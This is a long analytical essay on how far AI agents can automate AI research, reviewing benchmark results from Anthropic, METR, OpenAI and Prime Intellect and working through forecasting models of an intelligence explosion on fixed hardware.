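METR (2026) warns that evidence on what agents can do is biased because people are more likely to report successes. Anthropic avoids some of this bias by repeating a test with each model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

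On this task AI research behaves like software, because the goal is fixed and the agent can rewrite the code, run it and time it repeatedly. But Anthropic warns that the speedup multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't measure how much faster real training becomes.

METR's own test started from code with much less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same hardware. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gain that survived careful checking, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates,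 with a lot of uncertainty, that a 1% gain costs about $2,500 of human labour, most of which goes on ideas that fail. The best agent was cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, or less than three days of human work.

The two tests used different models, but the starting points probably explain most of the gap between 52 times and 1.5%. Code that nobody has optimised has many easy improvements left, and the speedrun's contributors had already made most of theirs. A company's real training code is closer to the speedrun's code.

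Human and AI contributions to the speedrun also differ in kind. Muon, a human contribution, is a new rule for updating the model during training. It cut the time by 21%, and developers have since used it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Cunningham and Shetty count two AI contributions, which cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. One replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls, and the other merged two chip operations. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* agent did better on a less optimized program. It tried about 700 changes in two days, kept about 20, and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy considered the gains real but not novel research.

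### Making a messy problem checkable

People can sometimes turn a research question into a task with a score, and agents have done well on such tasks. Anthropic's researchers did this for a question in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic reports that nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers spent their week tuning four existing methods, whereas the agents could try anything. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases, so the high score in the small setting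 only partly answered the original question.

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, turned one piece of data work into a search, though data work had looked like the part of AI research least similar to software. It fixed the model, the training code and the test, and let an agent look for the best mixture of data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent raised the score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating the best mixture that people at Hugging Face had found after more than 200,000 hours of H100 time, although it started from what they had learned in that work. It also found flaws in the benchmarks. The search made the work checkable, but it still took 11,000 H100-hours, which a lab with fixed hardware would have to take from other experiments.

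Sometimes people can remove the compute cost as well. A team from several universities, Google and Meta wanted a better rule for deciding when a model should start another attempt at a problem and when it should give up. They generated and stored many attempts in advance so that an agent could test thousands of rules without running the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, the search cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes. The resulting rule was as accurate as the usual method of generating 64 answers and taking a vote, and used about 70% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model produces).

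A forecaster who sorts research tasks by how easy they are to check today will therefore underestimate what agents can take over. But in all three cases people chose the question and built the test, both of which are part of research.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose what to do next in open-ended investigations, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. For each one, it showed a model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

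These were moments when the researcher was already going wrong. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The overall rate depends on how often researchers go wrong. If one step in ten is a detour, 64% on the detours and 20% on the rest give

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%

With those odds, an agent working alone would usually choose a worse step than the researcher. It could still be very useful as an adviser, provided the researcher can tell which of its suggestions are good.

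Poor choices do more harm when experiments need a lot of computing. An agent that chooses a bad program to test wastes a few seconds of computing, but one that chooses a bad training run uses chips that could have tested a better idea. When hardware is fixed, weak judgement therefore does the most harm in work that resembles experimental science.

### Open-ended research

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers, so that agents could not look up the answers, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, credits for chips, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

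The agents did the work that can be specified in advance. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* says they read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their main problem was how they pursued their ideas. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, says reviewers found some of the proposed directions impressive. But the agents abandoned those directions after testing them on poor or artificial data, gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and never changed course after that.

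This fits neither comparison very well. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one stopped seven hours early, so neither money nor time held them back. They lacked one kind of research labour, the judgement to tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good idea. An intelligence explosion needs AI to supply that judgement too, and faster chips or cheaper experiments would not have fixed these two papers.

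Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days for comparison. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, also went badly, but in a different way. It used up the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

A task can leave the method open and still have a clear score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss. The agents start from a script that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. They have to find the improvements themselves, but they know that a better method exists, which researchers often don't know. A good score would therefore be weaker evidence that AI can do open-ended research than a good paper in Kirgis's test.

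### Everyday work at an AI company

Real research mixes all of these tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users, the lowest figure in this breakdown by type of work. The 25% figure fits poorly with a simple version of the software comparison, because making models run efficiently should be one of the most software-like parts of AI research. A likely explanation is that a single kernel is easy to test on its own, whereas code for a large serving system has to work with everything around it. In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI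 claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Those figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Through August, few of those tasks involved high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November figures, reports that OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the key ideas behind two of its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

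### Is the gap closing?

Scores are rising on judgement as well as optimisation. Anthropic's models gained 13 percentage points in five months at choosing the next step. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their 23% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled their 13% rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the speedrun, only the newer models found anything. OpenAI's trend is harder to interpret because staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave agents as the agents improved. Kirgis and colleagues have run their shadow test only once, so it has no trend yet.

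Anthropic argues that research taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that taste matters less than people think, because ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. The results on open-ended research count against the second argument more than the first. Kirgis's two agents failed at something much smaller than inventing the transformer, which was noticing that an ordinary experiment had been a poor test. Their own automated reviews had raised many of the objections that experts made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An agent that can identify a flaw but doesn't act on it may be closer to good judgement than one that can't see it, and better training or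 a better surrounding program might be enough to make it act.

Anthropic adds that progress would compound even if AI never acquired taste, because people could spend all their time setting directions, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, if setting directions takes 5% of the time and everything else becomes instant, research goes at most 20 times faster. At 9% the limit is 11 times, and at 2% it is 50. Speedups that large could produce several years of dramatic progress, but a 20-fold speedup assumes that people can set directions for 20 times as much work equally well. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck and that its staff generate far more ideas than they can pursue.

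## Running the forecast under each comparison

A forecaster can find out which parameters matter most by rerunning one model and changing one number each time. The runs below use convenient numbers and are illustrations, not predictions. They combine the Jones equation with the constant-elasticity formula for research effort and start on the day AI takes over all the research at a company whose hardware stays fixed. Until then, efficiency doubled every nine months, growing about 2.5-fold a year. Automation multiplies research labour by 100, labour and experiment compute have equal shares, and λ is 0.5, slightly above the estimate from chess.

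### The jump on the first day

| σ | ρ | Increase in research effort | Increase in the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |

A hundredfold increase in thinking speeds up progress by 3.2 times at most. The gain is this small because the number of experiments hasn't grown and because λ is below 1.

The second loss applies only if the extra labour comes from more copies. If the same number of researchers instead think a hundred times faster, they will duplicate no more work than before, so progress would be 10, 6 or 2 times faster.

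### The next ten doublings

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. In the first case, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for thinking (θ = 1). The pace of progress is then proportional to A^(λ−β) for any value of σ.

If r is 1.25, then β is 0.4 and each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by about 7%, so the pace has doubled after ten doublings. If r is 0.6, then β is 0.83 and each doubling cuts the pace by about a fifth, leaving a tenth of it after ten doublings.

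With σ at 1, the thousandfold gain takes 1.7 years if r is 1.25 and 9.3 years if r is 0.6. At the old pace it would have taken 7.5 years, so the automated company ends up slower if r is 0.6. But the old pace depended on growing staff and compute. A company with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed chips would need about 13 years if r is 1.25 and about a century if r is 0.6.

The next table gives the years needed for a thousandfold gain, including the case where experiments get no cheaper (θ = 0).

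| σ | r = 1.25, θ = 1 | r = 1.25, θ = 0 | r = 0.6, θ = 1 | r = 0.6, θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 33 |
| 0.83 | 2.2 | 10 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 29 | 21 | About 300 |

No company will keep its hardware fixed for 29 years, so the large numbers only mean that progress fades. When σ is 1 and experiments keep needing as much compute, the pace falls to about a third of its starting level over the ten doublings, even though r is above 1. With equal shares, r would have to exceed 2 to keep the pace from falling.

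The bottom row with θ at 0 is a strong form of the experimental-science comparison. Setting σ to 2 gives the software-like comparison. With r still at 1.25, the thousandfold gain takes 12 months, and less than a month longer if experiments get no cheaper. Two forecasters who agree on r, λ and the size of the automated workforce can therefore disagree about whether the same gain takes one year or 29.

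### Adding a fixed wait

Now suppose that each new model takes three months to train, that no research happens during training, and that the AI researchers improve only when the new model is ready. The other settings are the same as in the 1.7-year run. The result depends on how much the company improves each model before training it.

| Gain per generation | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
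| 2-fold | 54 months |
| 4-fold | 44 months |
| 10-fold | 47 months |

A company that trains a new model after every doubling spends 30 months waiting. One that trains only after each tenfold gain waits nine months, but it uses its old model for research for too long. Even the best of these choices more than doubles the time. The run probably overstates the delay, because researchers can work while a model trains and the old pace of one doubling every nine months already included some waiting.

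### Which parameter matters most

The next table changes one setting at a time, starting from a central run with σ at 1, θ at 1, r at 1.25 and no fixed wait. The ranges roughly follow the evidence on each parameter, except the range for labour, which is a guess. When λ changes, r stays the same.

| Setting changed | Values tried | Time for a thousandfold gain | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
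| None | | 21 months | 32-fold |
| r | 0.6 or 2 | 112 or 14 months | 8-fold or 190-fold |
| λ | 0.39 or 1 | 28 or 5 months | 12-fold or unlimited |
| σ | 0.5 or 2 | 46 or 12 months | 4-fold or 1,200-fold |
| Increase in labour | 10-fold or 1,000-fold | 37 or 12 months | 6-fold or 1,500-fold |
| θ | 0 | 50 months | 11-fold |
| Wait per generation | 3 months | 44 months | 4-fold |
| Compute's share | Two thirds | 30 months | 9-fold |

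The rows are ordered by their effect on the time for a thousandfold gain. The largest effect is from r, with an eightfold difference between its two values. λ has the second-largest effect, and compute's share has the smallest.

The order has two exceptions. First, θ looks unimportant only because σ is 1 in the central run. If σ is 0.5, lowering θ from 1 to 0 raises the time from 3.8 years to 29, nearly as large an effect as r has, so a forecaster should estimate σ and θ together. Second, the size of the initial jump matters more than r in the first year. Varying σ changes the first-year gain by a factor of 300, while varying r changes it by a factor of about 24. Forecasts of what happens soon after automation therefore depend most on σ, λ and the size of the workforce, while forecasts of whether progress keeps speeding up depend most on r and θ.

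### Forethought's 60% and 20%

The closest published equivalent of these runs is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that, after full automation, more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and a roughly 20% chance that more than ten years do. A year of progress means the amount that better software and more compute together have recently produced in a year. Compute is fixed in the model, so all further progress must come from software. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times faster than it has recently.

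The simulation sets σ at 1 and assumes that experiments get no cheaper and that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risk. It then draws the other numbers at random from wide ranges, thousands of times if needed, and counts how often each outcome occurs.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, counting labour only | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
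| Speed-up exponent for extra labour (λ × labour's share) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Years of progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden's middle figure of 1.2 is not comparable with the estimates of r near 1, because they have already multiplied it by labour's share, which they put at one half. Without that factor, their figure is λ/β = 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. Part of the difference from the other estimates arises because they count a smarter model as equivalent to extra copies.

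They reached 1.2 by adjusting the 1.4 for computer vision much as Eth and Davidson did. Increases took it to 4, and an allowance for fixed hardware brought it down to 1.7. They then added a new reduction, to 1.2, to allow for improvements getting harder to find before full automation arrives. Each step is a judgement, and leaving out either reduction would give a much more explosive forecast.

The initial speed-up has a large effect on the headline numbers. The model draws it from a distribution that gives equal weight to each doubling between 2 and 32. If the speed-up stayed constant, fitting three years of progress into one would require a speed-up above 6, which has a probability of ln(32/6) ÷ ln(16), or 60%. Fitting ten years into one would require a speed-up above 20, which has a probability of 17%. The full model gives 57% and 18% for the same outcomes, because over a year the runs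 that accelerate and the runs that slow down nearly cancel out. Feedback matters more for short bursts. The chance of fitting three years of progress into four months is about 21% with a constant speed-up and 41% in the full model.

So the 60% is largely a forecast of the jump on the first day. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase in labour. Their formula penalises the extra copies for duplicating work but not the extra speed, which gives 2.8 × 5.5, or about 15-fold. Treating all 900 as copies would give about 8-fold, which happens to be the middle of their range. They also used researchers' widely varying guesses, and deliberately chose a low range because earlier AI systems may already have found the easy improvements.

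Fixing σ at 1 matters even more than these choices. If σ were 0.5, with equal shares and each experiment still needing as much compute, research effort could never double, so software progress could never double in speed, and both headline probabilities would fall to about zero. Davidson and Houlden call the assumption important, but their 60% estimate doesn't account for the chance that it is wrong.

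They also ran a version in which training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, which gave almost the same results as before, 57% and 19%. That version doesn't test a fixed wait, because the company in their model can always use efficiency gains to shorten a run. A version in which AI takes over gradually gave 59% and 32%, but they also raised both the returns and the distance to the limits.

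### What forecasters said in a survey

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which combines bigger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The respondents were 8 experts with experience of forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

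The survey and Forethought asked different questions, so these figures can't be compared directly with Forethought's much higher 60%. Forethought assumes that AI has already automated the research, whereas the survey's figures include the chance that this doesn't happen in time. If the experts accepted Forethought's 60% for what follows automation, their 20% would imply a one in three chance of automation early enough to matter. Forethought also holds hardware fixed, while the survey allowed it to grow.

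The conditional forecasts help explain the disagreement. On the assumption that AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the median forecasts were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. So the superforecasters mostly doubted that AI would reach that level, while the experts probably already expected it to. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Perhaps they expected compute or waiting time to hold research back.

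The survey had 18 participants, so a few different answers could move these medians a lot. METR notes that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey also dates from August 2025, before most of the progress in research agents.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when milestones will arrive. It assumes that companies go as fast as technically feasible, and its model lets hardware grow. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

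METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for its complexity, as it has 33 parameters and the simpler model has 8. Changing a single parameter, which determines whether the length of task AI can handle grows faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

The project has since reduced its dependence on that parameter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated the date from the length of coding tasks, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. For the second method, Kokotajlo guesses that AI now makes coding 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.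 With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team got from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. In the same update, they began to simulate the leading model's training run, which somewhat slowed the forecast progress after automation.

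The latest forecast is much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at 50%.

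They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance for 2027 is under 50%, but not far under. Because one company's measured pace can move the forecast this far, the forecast depends heavily on that measurement and on whether the pace continues. It also covers only when automation arrives, so what follows on fixed hardware remains an open question.

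### The 15% that AI would need to give back

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Among past models, those trained with ten times as much compute scored about 15 points higher. If better algorithms work as well as more compute, each extra point requires about 15% more efficiency. With r at 1, it takes about 15% more research effort to keep producing such gains. For the feedback to sustain itself, a model one point better must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

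Here r is 1 and the response of capability to efficiency is 6.5, so the response of research effort to capability has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Productivity growth from 1 to 4 over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold.

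The 9% is closer to an upper limit than a best guess for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's tasks, not the whole research effort. If labour counts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point.

The threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on r. If r is 0.5, AI would have to return 31% per point. If r is 2.1, as a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency implies, the threshold would be 7%, which is below the observed 9%. The threshold also assumes that better algorithms help as much when the size of training runs is fixed as they did while runs were growing.

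An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. The AI Futures Project cites Anthropic surveys in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At the usual 15 ECI points a year, the speed-up grew about 13% per point. But the first survey covered 30 heavy users and the later one covered a different group. The newer model was also above the usual trend, which would lower the 13% figure.

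Another check on the threshold uses older estimates, which suggest that one more ECI point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more AI copies. The gain in research effort is that percentage times the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. A 15% gain would therefore require spending half the budget on them at the high end of the range and all of it at the low end. That share was probably small until recently, but it could be large in a fully automated company, so a result below the threshold today is weak evidence about what happens after automation.

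### Combining the runs

If a forecaster is unsure which comparison is right, averaging the parameters and running the model once would hide how much the forecasts differ. Suppose the software-like run (σ = 2, θ = 1) and the experimental-science run (σ = 0.5, θ = 0) seem equally likely, with r at 1.25 in both. The first takes one year to reach a thousandfold gain and the second takes 29 years.

The average of the two σ values is 1.25, and with θ at 0.5 the thousandfold gain takes 19 months. But the same two cases have ρ values of 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25, equivalent to a σ of 0.8. With θ still at 0.5, the gain takes 4.7 years. σ and ρ express the same assumption, yet averaging σ gives a value above the threshold of 1, while averaging ρ gives a σ below it. The forecaster doesn't believe the gain will take either 19 months or 4.7 years.

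It is better to run the model separately for each case and then weight the results. The next table uses invented weights, each split equally between an r of 1.25 and an r of 0.6.

| Scenario | Weight | Years to a thousandfold gain, r = 1.25 | Years to a thousandfold gain, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-like (σ = 2, θ = 1) | 30% | 1 | 5.4 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1, θ = 1) | 30% | 1.7 | 9.3 |
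| Experimental science (σ = 0.5, θ = 0) | 40% | 29 | About 300 |

The forecast is then a 30% chance of a thousandfold gain within two years, a 30% chance that the gain takes five to ten years, and a 40% chance that progress fades long before reaching it. Readers who disagree can change a weight and recalculate the forecast to see where they differ.

Splitting r equally in every row is too simple, because beliefs about r and σ are connected. On OpenAI's figures, growth in staff alone gives an r of about 1.3, and also counting compute lowers it to 0.96. A forecaster who thinks labour is nearly all that matters should lean towards the first figure, and one who thinks experiments matter should lean towards the second. If r has a 70% chance of being 1.25 in the software-like scenario, the chance of the fast outcome rises from 30% to 36%. λ and β need the same care. Davidson and Houlden draw r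 and the exponent for extra labour separately, so a high λ comes with a high β. They justify this by arguing that the evidence is mainly about the ratio.

The August update by the AI Futures Project shows how to include limits that the model leaves out. The project runs the three methods of estimating dates separately and combines the results by weight. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, worries about serial steps in research that nobody has modelled. To allow for them, he gives each run a 25% chance of being subject to a rule, instead of lowering a parameter. Under the rule, the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes at least six months. This changes the very fast runs but not the slow ones. He also thinks the model is too confident about when automated coding will arrive, so he cuts its 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%,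 and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

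## Tests that vary compute and research labour

The forecasts of one year and 29 years for a thousandfold gain differ only in their values of σ and θ. Past growth is little help in estimating either, because AI companies hired staff and bought chips at the same time. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 49-fold between 2022 and 2025, and its staff about 13-fold. If compute and staff had equal shares at the start, research effort grew 28-fold with a σ of 2 and 20-fold with a σ of 0.5. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, so r is 0.99 with the higher σ and 1.10 with the lower. Nobody knows r that precisely, so the record fits both values of σ. Telling them apart requires a test that changes one input while holding the other fixed, or a case where that happened by accident.

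### Randomised budgets

Ho and Whitfill want to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much they invent with each. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise research labour as well. Some teams would get extra people, some extra chips, some both, and some neither. Companies normally give chips to teams that are already doing well, which makes chips look more useful than they are. Random assignment removes that bias.

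The table shows a team's research effort relative to normal, assuming that labour and compute start with equal shares. The speed of progress changes by this ratio raised to the power λ.

| Change | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Twice the researchers and twice the compute | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the researchers | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| A tenth of the compute | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

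Doubling both inputs measures λ, because σ doesn't affect the result. If progress becomes 1.41 times as fast, λ is 0.5. Finding σ also requires doubling each input separately. If σ is 1, the speedup factor from doubling researchers multiplied by the factor from doubling compute equals the factor from doubling both. If σ is below 1, the product is smaller, because a shortage of one input limits the gain from adding the other. This comparison works for any λ and any shares.

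However, the numbers in the first row are very close. Suppose λ is 1 and the results of equally equipped teams typically vary by a factor of two. With doubled budgets, a company would need nearly 1,000 teams before the gap between the results predicted for a σ of 2 and a σ of 0.5 was twice the standard error. With tenfold budgets, it would need about a dozen. If λ is 0.5, it would need four times as many teams in either case. So a useful trial has to change budgets drastically. Cunningham and colleagues call the design expensive and cite no completed trial.

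The results could also be misleading. Teams in one company talk to each other, so a team with few chips can use what a better-equipped team finds, which hides part of the effect of having fewer chips. A trial of a few months would miss the higher σ that tends to appear in estimates over longer periods.

Neither kind of budget trial measures θ, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. To measure it, a company could return to questions it once settled with large trials and find the smallest trial that gives the same answers with today's methods. If efficiency has risen tenfold and the smallest reliable trial has shrunk tenfold, θ is near 1. Ho and Whitfill propose checking how well methods carry over from small runs to large ones, which would provide part of the evidence. They admit that a check at full scale takes as much compute as a frontier training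 run, so few organisations could do it.

### Asking managers

The cheapest test that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is a survey in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The same arithmetic applies to the answers, and small differences in them change the result a lot. A manager's answers of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 imply that the two inputs are perfect substitutes, while answers of 1.3, 1.3 and 2 imply a σ of about 0.4, which would limit the speed-up from unlimited labour to 1.6-fold. Few people can guess a speed-up that accurately, and many would round 1.3 to 1.5.

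Asking managers about having ten times as many researchers would produce more varied answers, but no manager has experience of that. Managers also compete for chips inside their companies, which gives them a reason to say that chips matter. The survey would still be worth running because it costs almost nothing and could reveal large differences between teams. If pretraining managers say they need chips and the people who build tools around finished models say they need staff, it would be a mistake to estimate a single σ for all of AI research.

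### Agents as the research labour

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI labour in place of people. An experimenter would give copies of an agent the same starting program and randomise each copy's budgets for thinking and for experiments. The copies start with the same knowledge and don't talk to each other, and the experimenter can raise their budgets a hundredfold without hiring anyone.

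A flat curve would be hard to interpret, though. If an agent gets ten times as much thinking and finds nothing more, it may be short of chips, or it may have found everything within its ability. The experimenter can tell which by giving it more chips as well. If the curve stays flat, the agent's ability is the limit.

METR came close to this design in July 2026, when it gave agents up to $10,000 each to speed up the NanoGPT training task. The two oldest models soon stopped making progress. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, well into the thousands of dollars. But spending on thinking and spending on experiments rose together, so these results, like the historical record, can't separate the effects of the two.

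Each agent had four machines with eight chips apiece, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a less wasteful setup would have cut the cost without raising the best result much. In earlier runs with a single machine, the agents used their thinking budget about half as fast and seemed slightly less ambitious. More chips mainly reduced waiting time, which suggests that ideas limited the agents more than compute did on this task.

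People working on the same task used far less compute. METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them and had each spent $3,000–4,000 on chips in total. At METR's figures of about 24 hours per record and $150 an hour, their labour was worth about $90,000, so chips were less than a tenth of the cost. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Labour got cheaper, and its share of the budget fell from over nine tenths to under a third. This would be evidence for a low σ only if the agents had been choosing the cheapest mix of labour and compute. They weren't, because METR's setup gave them continuous access to the chips.

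### Better researchers on the same chips

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* varied the quality of the labour by running 18 models on the company's step-counting version of the NanoGPT task. Every run had eight chips and no internet access. After one day, Claude Fable 5's best run had cut the steps from 3,290 to 3,010 and GPT-5.5's had cut them to 3,234, so Fable 5's reduction was five times as large on the same hardware. The ranking barely changed when the models were compared after an equal number of experiments instead of equal time, so the better models weren't simply running more trials.

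Nearly all the models had similar ideas. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed it for a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline trials and retried old failures after the recipe had changed. In 42 runs, the agent discovered that results vary slightly even when a trial is repeated from the same random starting point. Because this variation is small, an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes from one starting point and detect differences that would otherwise take more trials to find. This is how Davidson expects automated researchers to substitute thinking for experiments, and it counts against a very low ceiling.

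The evidence comes from a task with short trials that need only eight chips. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day but needed almost eight more days to save another 284. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the company is not strongly convinced that the methods would work in real training.

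The Decoder notes that METR's July test left out Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On Prime Intellect's task, Fable 5 eventually saved about twice as many steps as Opus 4.8, the best model METR tested, so METR's estimate of what agents can do on the speedrun is probably already too low.

METR's estimate is also sensitive to the assumed cost of human labour. The $3,300 limit for Opus 4.8 is based on the assumption that a 1% gain costs $2,500 of labour. If it costs $1,000, the limit is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the limit is $14,400. METR's contributors could only guess at their hours, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures.

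### The speedrun's own history

The public NanoGPT speedrun shows what people achieved with plenty of ideas and few chips. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and inventions made in the speedrun for 1.6. Much of the speedup therefore relied on research, including experiments, that others had already done. In its July study, METR estimated that an original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as an imported one.

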